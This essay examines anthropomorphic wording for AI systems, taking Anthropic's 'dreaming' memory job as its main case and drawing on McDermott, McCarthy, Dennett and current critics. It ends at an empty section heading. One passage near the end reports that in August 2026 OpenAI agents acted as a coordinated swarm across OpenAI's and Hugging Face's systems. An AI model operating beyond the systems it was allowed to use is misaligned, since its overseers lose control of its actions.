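# Anthropomorphic Language in AI: Its Effects on Models, Users and Engineers

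## What anthropomorphic language is and where it acts

Anthropomorphic language is wording that attributes human mental states, actions, biology or ways of communicating to a machine. For example, in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave the name "dreaming" to a scheduled job that reviews an AI agent's past sessions and tidies its notes. SiliconANGLE extended the metaphor in its headline, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream' so they don't sleep on the job* (2026).

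Anthropic also describes the job without the metaphor, as "a scheduled process" in its launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), and as "an asynchronous job" (one that runs in the background) on its developer page, *Dreams*. Nothing in the procedure requires the name, but the name could still matter in any of three ways.

The word "dream" may be part of the model's input. The blog claudefa.st reproduces the instructions for a related feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and they open with "You are performing a dream". Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list that the software firm Piebald extracts from the program's code, has an entry titled "Dream memory consolidation". A model computes its output from its input, so in principle any word in the input can change the output. Experiments are needed to find out whether "dream" makes the notes better, worse or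 hardly different.

Users may also see the word on a product page or in the news and form expectations about what the agent can do. In *I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*, a WIRED writer objects to the name and asks for an end to features whose names "rip off human cognitive processes". One journalist's complaint doesn't show that anybody has misjudged an agent because of its name.

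Engineers may reason with the word "dreaming". Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the hippocampus, a brain structure that captures experiences as they happen. In a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the agent's running logs correspond to the hippocampus, and the dreaming job corresponds to the replay that happens in a sleeping brain. Paul Sawers's *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (2026) collects similar remarks about the Claude Code feature, including one from an IBM product manager, who wrote, "That's literally what your brain does during REM sleep". OpenClaw, an open-source agent, takes the comparison further. Its documentation page, *Dreaming*, describes a nightly run, by default at three in the morning, with a light phase, then a REM phase, then a deep phase. In people, deep sleep normally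 comes before the night's first REM sleep, so OpenClaw's engineers seem to have borrowed the names of the sleep stages without following their order.

Each of these routes needs its own evidence. A survey of users can show whether the word "dream" leads them to expect too much, but not whether it improves an agent's notes. The word could also help the model while misleading the public, in which case a company could keep it in the prompt and take it off the product page.

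### What the model receives

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The initial text is called the prompt.

Users type only part of that text. Developers put standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the user's message. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers that a user's message is a small part of what Claude receives, and that much of the rest comes from the system prompt, memory and files. Piebald's list of prompts for Claude Code alone had grown to 515 by June 2026. Few users will ever look at these prompts, so a person can work with an agent every day without knowing which mental words its instructions contain.

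An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the steps the model writes down. The model writes a request to open a file or visit a website, the program does this and pastes the result into the text, and this repeats until the task is over.

The kind of agent memory involved in "dreaming" is also text. Training sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, which don't change when an agent "remembers" something. Instead, the program saves notes to a file and later puts them back into the prompt. Sawers reports that in Claude Code this file is called MEMORY.md and the program reloads it at the start of each session. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's definition of agent memory likewise excludes changes to the weights, and it also leaves out anything a model picks up within a single conversation and compaction, in which the model summarises older parts of a conversation to save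 space.

A name on a product page cannot affect a running model unless somebody also writes it into the prompt, though it could reach a later model through training data. A word in a clean-up prompt can also affect later sessions, because the notes written during the clean-up go into their prompts. If the word "dream" led a model to write vaguer notes, every session that loaded those notes would start with less precise information.

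The usual technical term for a model merging, correcting and deleting stored notes between sessions is "memory consolidation". It sounds drier than "dreaming", but it also comes from the science of the sleeping brain, and "memory" was applied to people long before it was applied to computers. A neutral instruction has to describe the procedure itself, such as "merge duplicate notes". "Dreaming" is an operation label, a name that is separate from the step it refers to.

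A researcher who wants to find out what a label does needs a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the wording under test. Anthropic has produced one, perhaps unintentionally. One version of its *Dreams* invites developers to let Claude "reflect on past sessions", and another uses "review" in an otherwise identical sentence. The Claude Code prompt is a messier case because it immediately describes the dream as "a reflective pass over your memory files", so removing "dream" would still leave "reflective".

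### Words about a system and behaviour by a system

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism by description occurs when journalists, politicians or copywriters use human words about a system, such as saying that software is "dreaming". This requires no change to the software, so a newspaper can anthropomorphise even a spreadsheet. Anthropomorphism by design occurs when makers build humanlike language or other humanlike attributes into a system, such as a chatbot that apologises or speaks in a warm voice.

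Separate research covers anthropomorphic design, including the language a system produces. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 395 cases of chatbot output from 50 sources and sorts the humanlike expressions in them into 19 types. One example is "Please don't hate me," from Microsoft's Bing Chat. A reader can see emotion in that output even if nobody has described the system in emotional terms.

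People can interpret the same words or behaviour from a machine differently. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) reserve "humanlikeness" for features that a designer puts into a robot, and "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities that people then attribute to it. They imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows robot design, may recognise the eyes as decoration meant to put people at ease. Phillips and de Visser complain that researchers have often used "anthropomorphic" for both the features and the attribution, which makes it hard to tell which of them produces the benefits that experiments find.

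Description also needs to be distinguished from design, though one can easily become the other, as in OpenClaw. The label "dreaming" is description. But after each run that turns up useful material, OpenClaw's software also has a model write a short narrative entry in a "Dream Diary." The metaphor is then part of what the system does, and users can read the result. If users with the diary trusted the agent more than users without it, a researcher would learn about the effect of the diary but little about the effect of the name.

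### Four kinds of human wording

Inie and colleagues sort anthropomorphic descriptions into four categories drawn from earlier critical writing. They invented sixteen products for a survey and wrote two versions of a short pitch for each. The survey found no overall gain in trust from human wording. The examples below come from the pitches.

| Category | What the wording does | Human wording | Neutral rewording |
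|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | Credits the machine with thought, knowledge or memory | A restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" | It "creates a model of your dining inclinations" |
| Agency | Presents the machine as acting with some intention or independence | A truck "always chooses the most optimal route" | It "is always sent along the most optimal route" |
| Biological metaphor | Gives the machine a body or organs | A legal program's "digital neurons digest all data" | Its "algorithms process all data" |
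| Communicator | Presents input and output as conversation | A language tutor "will speak back to you" | It "will output speech to you" |

Inie and colleagues used something close to a test for the cognizer category. They looked words up in FrameNet, a database that lists the roles a word implies. The verb "imagine", for instance, implies a Cognizer, someone who does the imagining. If a sentence puts a computer system in that role, it attributes cognition to the system. They used the Communicator role in the same way for verbs of speech. Agency is harder to identify because machines do many things in an ordinary mechanical sense, so they counted an active verb only where it implied some intention or independence.

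The categories overlap. A computer that "decides" is both a cognizer and an agent. "Dreaming" seems to belong with both the cognizers and the biological metaphors, since a dream is an experience and also something a sleeping body does.

Neutral rewording is harder than the table suggests. Inie and colleagues replaced "neural network" with "weighted network" and "machine learning" with "machine conditioning", phrases that hardly anyone outside their survey uses. If readers prefer the original, the reason may be its human wording or just its familiarity. In the agency pairs, several of the neutral versions add that the product "is programmed to" do its work, which reminds readers of the people behind it and so changes the content as well as the tone. Inie and colleagues also rewrote only the category under test and left other human wording in place, so the truck "never gets tired or distracted"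 in both versions. This choice is defensible because it isolates one category at a time, but it means that "neutral" is a matter of degree.

### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphic language would have little effect on people if they were not already inclined to see human qualities in things. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the standard psychological account of that inclination, the three-factor theory.

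One factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know a great deal about humans, and they use this knowledge to understand other things when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit. Another is effectance motivation, the wish to understand other agents and deal with them effectively. According to *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, a 2026 study that applies the theory to AI, this means that the harder a thing is to interpret, the more likely people are to explain it by intentions and mental states. The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the desire for company. The theory predicts that people who lack connection to other humans will anthropomorphize more.

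A name like "dreaming" plausibly works through the knowledge factor, since it brings a human process to mind as a possible description of what the machine does. The size of the effect should then depend on the reader. An engineer who has seen the job's code has a better explanation, and Phillips and de Visser expect familiarity with a machine's workings to limit what people attribute to it. A new user whose agent has just done something baffling has no such explanation and a strong motive to find one. The average effect across all readers could therefore be close to zero even if the name badly misled some of them.

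The theory is about people, so it applies to users and engineers. It does not explain how a word in a prompt affects a language model.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Critics of anthropomorphic language usually worry about a chain of effects in which human words make a system seem more capable, people trust it more, and then they depend on it where they shouldn't. Each effect has to be measured separately, and describing the later ones requires three distinct terms.

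Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by whether the person accepts or rejects that output. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how often it is right.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, which is 75 percent here. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, which is zero.

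Now suppose a friendlier name raises trust. What happens to calibration depends on where the user started.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 80 | 15 | 0% | 75% | 95 |
| The same user, more trusting | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| A wary user | 40 | 4 | 50% | 20% | 44 |
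| The wary user, more trusting | 72 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 77 |

The first user already accepts every right answer, so any extra reliance means accepting more wrong ones. The wary user was rejecting half of the right answers. With more trust, this user accepts 32 more right answers and one more wrong one, which raises total acceptance from 44 to 77, close to the 80 answers that are right. A questionnaire could show the same rise in trust for both users. It could also show a rise in trust when behaviour hasn't changed.

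Accepting as many answers as the assistant gets right does not show good calibration either. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times out of 100, and a user accepts four out of five answers at random. On average, the user accepts 80 answers, of which 64 are right and 16 are wrong, and rejects 16 right answers. That makes 32 mistakes, against 15 for the over-reliant user in the first row. A useful study therefore reports over-reliance and under-reliance separately. It should also consider how much harm each mistake does, since accepting a wrong diagnosis may be far worse than ignoring a correct one.

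Inie and colleagues could measure only opinions, because their sixteen products did not exist and there was no output for anyone to accept or reject. They could not test reliance, so they asked which of two products would give "better output" for its users. Each answer was a prediction about a system the person had never used.

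## The debate over mental words for machines since the 1950s

Critics have objected to mental words for machines for about as long as the field of artificial intelligence has existed. They tend to combine three charges: that the words are false, because no machine thinks or dreams; that they mislead people into believing untrue things about machines; and that they serve sellers by bringing in money and shifting blame away from companies. Writing for EPIC, an American privacy organisation, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) come close to making all three charges in one sentence of *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*. They call human-sounding talk about generative AI inaccurate and say that it worsens the technology's harms and lets large companies control the debate over regulation.

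The three charges are independent. "Sunrise" describes the sun's motion falsely but misleads no adult, and an accurate word can still help a company sell. An argument for one charge therefore doesn't support the other two, although people on both sides often write as if it did.

### Naming the field

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a grant proposal written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was already a marketing term then. The four men's problems ranged from programming languages to artificial neurons, and they needed a single name that would appeal to a funder and set the work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give much the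 same account.

The proposal also conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bender complains that calling this a "conjecture" avoided the work of supporting the claim or defining its terms. That seems a little unfair, because "conjecture" is the right word for a claim that nobody has yet supported, and saying that a machine could "simulate" intelligence claims less than saying it could be intelligent. The problem is that the field's name, "artificial intelligence", includes neither qualification.

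In the spring of 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of the field, preferred the duller name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks this name would have left "many fewer myths to contend with". He may be right, but Newell and Simon still used mental words to explain their term, saying that it covered "learning, problem solving, and pattern recognition". They later named a program the General Problem Solver and, as C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* records, presented it as a program that simulates human thought.

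People are still renaming the field. Strange (2026) reports in *Bend the Knee* that President Trump declared at a White House lunch on September 29, 2026 that artificial intelligence would now be called "Super Intelligence". The guests included the heads of Meta, Google and Microsoft. The announcement didn't change any software, so any immediate effect of the new name has to come through the people who hear it.

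### ELIZA and Weizenbaum's change of mind

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a conversation program. It followed simple rules, some of which Bender describes. One rule swapped "you" and "I" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Another looked for keywords, so that typing "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In its best-known version, ELIZA played a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's statements back. This was a clever choice because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

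In his 1966 article on ELIZA, Weizenbaum expected a program to lose its magic once someone explained its workings plainly enough. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was far less confident. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people. He also argued that computers should not be given certain jobs, however well they might do them.

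ELIZA is weak evidence for the critics of mental vocabulary who often cite it. The program's replies moved the secretary, though nobody had told her that it understood her. Her anthropomorphism came from the program's design, not from how people described it. At most, her story suggests that an accurate description may do little to counter humanlike behaviour, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by changing the description.

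### McDermott and the loop called UNDERSTAND

The classic argument about names came from an AI researcher. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) concedes that AI has always been "on the border of respectability" and describes the habits that keep it there. One is the use of wishful mnemonics, which name parts of a program after the mental abilities the programmer hopes they have.

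McDermott thought that naming code by its purpose was liberating in ordinary programming. Everyone who writes or reads a routine called COMPUTE-TAX knows what computing a tax involves, so they can check whether the routine does it. But when a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, nobody knows in advance what the program would have to do to understand. Finding that out was supposed to be the point of the research. Until proven innocent, McDermott wrote, such a researcher is "merely begging the question", by assuming what the research needs to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

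His remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anybody, including the researcher, still believed that it performed part of understanding. A researcher with a real theory could instead use a name such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, which describes what the code does. This name also makes clear the researcher's theory that finding intersections in a network of nodes amounts to understanding, so readers can decide whether they believe it.

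*Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a smaller example. Programs of the period often stored knowledge as labelled nodes joined by relations, so a program might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested renaming the second node G1073. The computer does exactly what it did before, but the claim that happiness is a G1073 "looks much more dubious" because all the program's apparent knowledge of minds came from the English labels.

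McDermott also applied the test to Conniver, a programming language he had helped create. He thought it had been dumb to call its multiple databases "contexts", because this made it sound easy to understand a sentence in context. Alex Turner's *Danger of suggestive terminology* reprints this passage and extends the complaint to current terms, including "reward", "agent" and "hallucination". McDermott observed that "GPS", short for General Problem Solver, had caused a good deal of needless excitement before it became "a colorless term" for a rather stupid puzzle-solving program. A wishful name can therefore stop misleading people once enough of them have seen what the program does.

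McDermott's argument is good, but narrower than many of its modern users suppose. He argued that a program's name is no evidence that it understands, which leaves open whether machines can understand. He was also discussing programs in which renaming a loop doesn't change the computation, whereas replacing "dream" with G0034 in a prompt could change what the model does. Removing the English names also gives a different result now. In 1976, it often left very little to admire. If Anthropic renamed the main loop of Claude Code G0034, the program would still find and repair faults in software. People can still doubt that this is understanding, but they can no longer say that the appearance of understanding comes entirely from the name.

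Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, objected more harshly and on different grounds. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he proposed that programmers call a bug an error, because "bug" suggests that the fault crept in by itself when in fact the programmer made it. He also wanted them to stop speaking of programs that want, know or expect things. People act one step at a time, so a programmer who pictures the program as a person will try to follow it through its steps. Dijkstra thought this wasted a great deal of effort, because a program can run in more ways than anybody can follow. He thought programmers should instead treat the program as a mathematical object and prove that it meets its specification.

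Dijkstra offered a real alternative to human terms for the software he had in mind, but it does not carry over to language models. Nobody has a formal specification of a good answer to an arbitrary question, or can derive one from billions of numerical weights. Someone who stops saying "the model expects" has to rely on observed behaviour or partial knowledge of the model's internals. Dijkstra's remark about bugs has held up better. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise argues that responsibility looks vaguer when a present-day system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed the system.

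### The case for mental words

McCarthy, who had named the field, also wrote the best early defence of using mental words for machines. He argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that crediting a machine with beliefs, intentions and wants is "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary because there may be no other way to express what we know about the machine's state.

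John McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) gives the everyday example of a customer at a cash machine who says that it thinks the account is short of money because "it doesn't yet know about the deposit I made this morning". Without knowing how the bank stores its records, the customer can explain why the machine refused and predict that it will pay out once the deposit is recorded. A bank engineer could say instead that the balance record has not been updated, but the customer would have no better grounds for that explanation.

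McCarthy held that describing a machine in mental terms is legitimate when the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us predict the machine's behaviour, repair it or improve it. He applied this standard to thermostats, which people have mocked ever since, but he ascribed only some mental qualities to them. A thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, but it has no beliefs about its own beliefs and does not love or hate. McCarthy used simple machines to check his definitions because everyone knows how they work, and did not think anyone needed this language to manage a thermostat. He thought it was most useful for machines whose workings we know only in part.

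McCarthy proposed two kinds of definition to make the use of mental words for machines more rigorous. One ties a mental word to an approximate theory, so that "belief" has a meaning within a rough account of the machine and may have none outside it. The other, which he called a second-order structural definition, involves assigning beliefs to all of the machine's states at once and asking whether the whole assignment makes sense of what the machine does, given its goals. We reject an assignment that makes the behaviour look senseless. It is fruitless to ask whether one particular state "really is" the belief that the room is cold.

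The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this sort of reasoning into a general theory in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). A person playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move in three ways. She could work from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what its program is designed to do, which he calls the design stance. She could also take the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects it to make the best move for something with those wants and beliefs. The physical stance is hopeless in practice and the design stance is slow, but the intentional stance works well enough for her to play a decent game.

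One of Dennett's examples contrasts with McDermott's. A chess programmer said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description was useful to opponents, though no line of the program's code specified this. The programmer had evidence of a tendency but no part of the program to attach the mental word to, whereas McDermott's researcher has labelled a part with a mental word without evidence of the ability. The two arguments are compatible, because a cautious engineer could give every loop a meaningless name and still, after watching the finished program for a month, report that it thinks the queen should come out early.

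The obvious worry is that this makes mental words too easy to apply. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will stay. Dennett replies that the lectern's supposed wishes add nothing to this prediction, since anyone who knows that it is a heavy object will make the same one. Mental words are justified only when they predict something that an equally simple description would miss.

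Dennett's standard supports some mental words better than others. "The agent remembers your project" leads a user to expect that facts from Monday will be available on Wednesday, and they usually are. "Dreaming" correctly leads the user to expect that something happens between sessions, but it is a poor guide to anything else. Human dreams are vivid, disordered and mostly forgotten soon after waking, and a job that merges duplicate notes should be none of these things. Someone who fully accepts Dennett's view could therefore still want Anthropic to choose another name.

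Success at prediction also shows only so much, because a mental word works where the machine resembles a person and fails where it does not, and the word does not indicate where the resemblance ends. For example, a colleague who remembers your project will still remember it after losing a notebook, but an agent that relies on a notes file will not remember it if the file disappears.

### Language models and "hallucination"

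Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's phrase in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She extended it from the names of program parts to the words researchers use for a program's behaviour and for the tests they give it. For example, naming a benchmark General Language Understanding Evaluation can lead people to assume that a program with a high score understands language well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Mitchell's advice to use deflationary language. It suggests saying that a system's output "contains that answer" instead of saying that the system knows the answer.

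Replacing "knows" with "contains" avoids a claim about inner states, but it also loses information. The output of a stopped clock contains the right time twice a day. When people say that somebody knows an answer, they partly mean that the person would give it again tomorrow, and would still give it if the question were worded differently. A closer substitute for "knows" is "gives that answer reliably, however one asks", which, unlike "contains", can be tested.

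In *Talking About Large Language Models*, first posted in 2022, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, asked what "knows" could mean for a language model. Suppose a user asks which country lies south of Rwanda and the model produces "Burundi". Shanahan argues that the model has in effect answered a different question, about which words are likely to come next given how words are distributed in human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow a certain phrase is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He accepts the intentional stance as a convenient shorthand, but worries that people will forget it is one when the machine talks so well.

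Shanahan makes this argument about the bare model, and he allows that the case for "belief" gets stronger when a larger system can check its output against the world. That concession applies to many more systems now than it did in 2022. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects its mistake is doing some of this checking. Companies also train current models on whether their answers succeed, so "what usually comes next in human writing" is now an incomplete description of even the bare model.

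"Hallucination" has attracted more complaints than any other word in the field. LaCroix and colleagues find that computer scientists introduced it several times. In 1982 a text-processing researcher used it for cases where a program completely misanalysed a text without "any indication" that it was wrong. Today's use is similar, but in 1982 such an error counted as a reason to doubt the whole system rather than as an occasional lapse. Image-processing researchers used the word approvingly in 1985 and 1999 for invented detail that was false but useful.

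The standard objection to the word "hallucination" is that it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model has no perceptions. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of an invented citation, where the model has produced a likely-looking sequence of words rather than seen a paper that doesn't exist.

"Confabulation" is the most popular alternative to "hallucination". Neurologists use it for patients who fill gaps in their damaged memories with false accounts and believe them. It fits better in one respect, since it describes making statements rather than seeing things, and the US standards agency NIST adopted it in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. But it still compares the model to a patient, and it suggests that the model has a damaged memory and sincerely believes what it says. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both words in *ChatGPT Is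 Bullshit* (2024). They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for truth. The word emphasizes that important lack of concern, though a reader may still picture a speaker who ought to have been concerned.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, avoid clinical terms and propose "undesirable output". That phrase is too broad, because it also covers insults and correct answers in the wrong language. Readers need to know that an invented citation is false and looks genuine. "False citation" conveys most of that without attributing anything to the machine.

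Bender and Inie also argue that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, and that the word "hallucination" hides this by making errors sound like separate episodes. They go too far in saying that there is no fundamental difference between the two within the system. Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), trained classifiers that could often detect a wrong answer from a model's internal activity. Bender and Inie's worry about the word is still sensible, and a survey could examine it by asking readers whether they think a model switches to a different process when it makes an error.

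### Proposals for a new vocabulary

The most systematic attempt to replace anthropomorphic terms is *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, which Nanna Inie, a co-author of the earlier survey of invented products, published with Zukerman and Bender in the journal *First Monday* in 2026. Their scheme has eight categories, according to Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (2026). They kept the four from the survey and added products of cognition, such as "skills"; emotion; comparisons with human roles, such as "tutor"; and names and pronouns.

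The rule behind their replacements is to describe software by what people use it for, and to make people the ones who act. These samples come from Glessmer and from Bender and Inie:

| Category | Common wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | "speech recognition" | "automatic transcription" |
| Cognition | "goal" | "success condition" |
| Products of cognition | "chatbots are good at" | "chatbots are good for" |
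| Communication | "prompt" | "text input" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Agency | "AI agent" | "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

They offer no replacements for emotional words, because they think machines have nothing for such words to describe. They warn that writers use these words without noticing, as when someone writes that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that a user had to "coax" it.

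Some of these are plain improvements. "Automatic transcription" makes the input and output clear to a newcomer, and "success condition" is the kind of name McDermott asked for. Others change the content. Replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT" removes the claim that the students got some help. The phrase for "AI agent" adds a criticism with the word "unverified", and Bender and Inie enjoy that it yields "a suitably gross acronym". That is fair enough in a campaign, but a researcher could not use the phrase as the neutral half of a minimal pair, because readers who liked the product less might be reacting to the insult.

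Rainer Rehak's *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) made a similar attempt before Inie, Zukerman and Bender. It proposed replacing "recognition", "memory" and "training" with better-fitting terms and dropping "agency" and "autonomy" entirely. Landymore's *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (2026) reports that the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American journalists follow, posted a reminder in September 2026 not to anthropomorphize AI, and that AI enthusiasts responded angrily.

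Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, is more selective. He sees no harm in asking a chatbot "Can you make a workout plan for me?", because "you" does not commit the speaker to thinking that Claude is alive. He does object when researchers say that models "cheat", because he thinks a misleading picture of the systems then spreads from research into headlines and policy. Judging words by what people infer from them seems better than banning a list of words, but it requires finding out what people infer.

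### Strategic polysemy

A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy innocent when it is just the ordinary flexibility of language, and strategic when a speaker benefits from a word carrying two meanings at once. They claim AI is full of one kind of strategic polysemy, which they name "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, uses it in public where the familiar meaning will impress people, and retreats to the definition when challenged.

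Their best example is "reasoning". In the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, Jason Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet they titled the paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Someone who reads only the title will take it that models reason, while anyone who objects can be referred to the caveat. "Agent" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In technical use it can mean little more than a program that turns inputs into outputs in a loop, while Google's public description mentions reasoning, planning and "a level of autonomy to make decisions".

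LaCroix and colleagues require only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intended it. This makes the charge easier to prove but also weaker, because nearly every technical term borrowed from ordinary speech will foreseeably confuse somebody. Their own list includes even "language model". They also depart from this standard when they write that the end-goal of both hype and panic is "the accumulation of capital". That is a claim about purpose, and foreseeable confusion is not evidence of purpose. Philip Agre, an AI researcher turned critic, was more careful in 1997. He thought that the vagueness of AI's vocabulary made its methods seem more widely applicable than they were, but he expressly denied that this was conscious deception.

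They also suggest, doubtfully, that until the 1990s human language about AI stayed largely among experts who understood its limits. Yet they quote a *New York Times* report, published about sixty years before the recent article they set beside it, that the US Navy expected its new computer to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". McDermott, moreover, thought that the experts were the first to fool themselves.

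The name "dreaming" fits the pattern rather well, since Anthropic has an evocative name for its product and a sober definition for anyone who asks. The WIRED writer who objected in May 2026 to names borrowed from human cognition was complaining about the evocative name. Its connotations seem to have reached press coverage. Tech.co's *Claude Will Soon Be Able to ‘Dream,’ According to Anthropic* told readers that the job was "closely mirroring what the human brain does when we sleep", a much stronger claim than the definition supports. But an honest company would also publish a plain definition beside a colourful name. To judge whether Anthropic is being honest, one would have to see whether it corrects people who take the name literally.

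### What each charge would need

An argument in August 2026 involved all three charges. AI agents at OpenAI had operated in a coordinated swarm across the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in plain English. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects the reactions. Patel had written of "civilizations" of agents that wanted and felt things, and others described some of the agents' shutdowns as self-sacrifice. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned instead that people who think of these systems as mere tools will take them to be more passive and stupid than they are.

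Whether it is false to call a model's action "self-sacrifice" depends on what the word requires. It seems to require that an agent ended its own run, that others benefited, that the agent acted because they would benefit, and that it gave up something it valued. The first two can be checked in logs. Research on the model's internals might provide evidence about the third. The fourth depends on whether a model can value anything, and the two sides disagree about that. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, hold that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. For Dennett, having beliefs mostly consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Neither complete logs nor more impressive behaviour would settle the disagreement, because it isn't about the behaviour.

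Deciding whether a mental word is false when applied to a machine takes conceptual argument as well as facts about how the system works. Each word has to be considered separately, and the answers can change. "Computer" was once a job title. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. If enough people use "hallucinate" to mean "produce a false statement that looks true", then models do hallucinate in that sense, and a critic has to argue that the old sense still misleads.

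That claim is about readers, so analyzing the word "hallucinate" cannot establish it. Testing it requires two texts that differ only in the word being tested, a separate group of readers for each, and questions with right answers, such as whether the dreaming job alters the model itself or just its notes. If the readers of "dreaming" make more mistakes, the name misleads. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is one of several studies that have questioned readers directly. A single experiment could support both Seth's claim that human words made Patel's readers think the agents had feelings and Shevlin's claim that drier words would have left them complacent.

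The claim that mental words benefit companies selling AI needs evidence about money and blame. Bender and Inie, like LaCroix and colleagues, cite a 2025 study by Tully and colleagues which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. This is suggestive, but the study measured knowledge, so evidence is still needed that a word like "dreaming" lowers knowledge or raises sales. Grand names can also cost researchers funding. McDermott suspected that researchers in "mechanical translation" could have kept their government funding under a humbler name, such as "word-by-word text manipulation". He was writing ten years after an official American report on the field's disappointing results had led to deep funding cuts.

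Hurley's survey of the August argument is evidence against a simple version of the charge, that human words are mainly a sales technique. If they were, AI companies' staff would probably favour them, but the staff disagree. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at Google DeepMind like Shevlin, wants to drop "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that the technology is a tool, while a researcher at the same company recommends picturing "guys living in computers". But staff opinions on social media are a poor guide to what a marketing department does. Better evidence would come from selling the same feature under two names and comparing how many customers sign up and, after a failure, how many of them blame the company.

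## How a word in a prompt changes what a model computes

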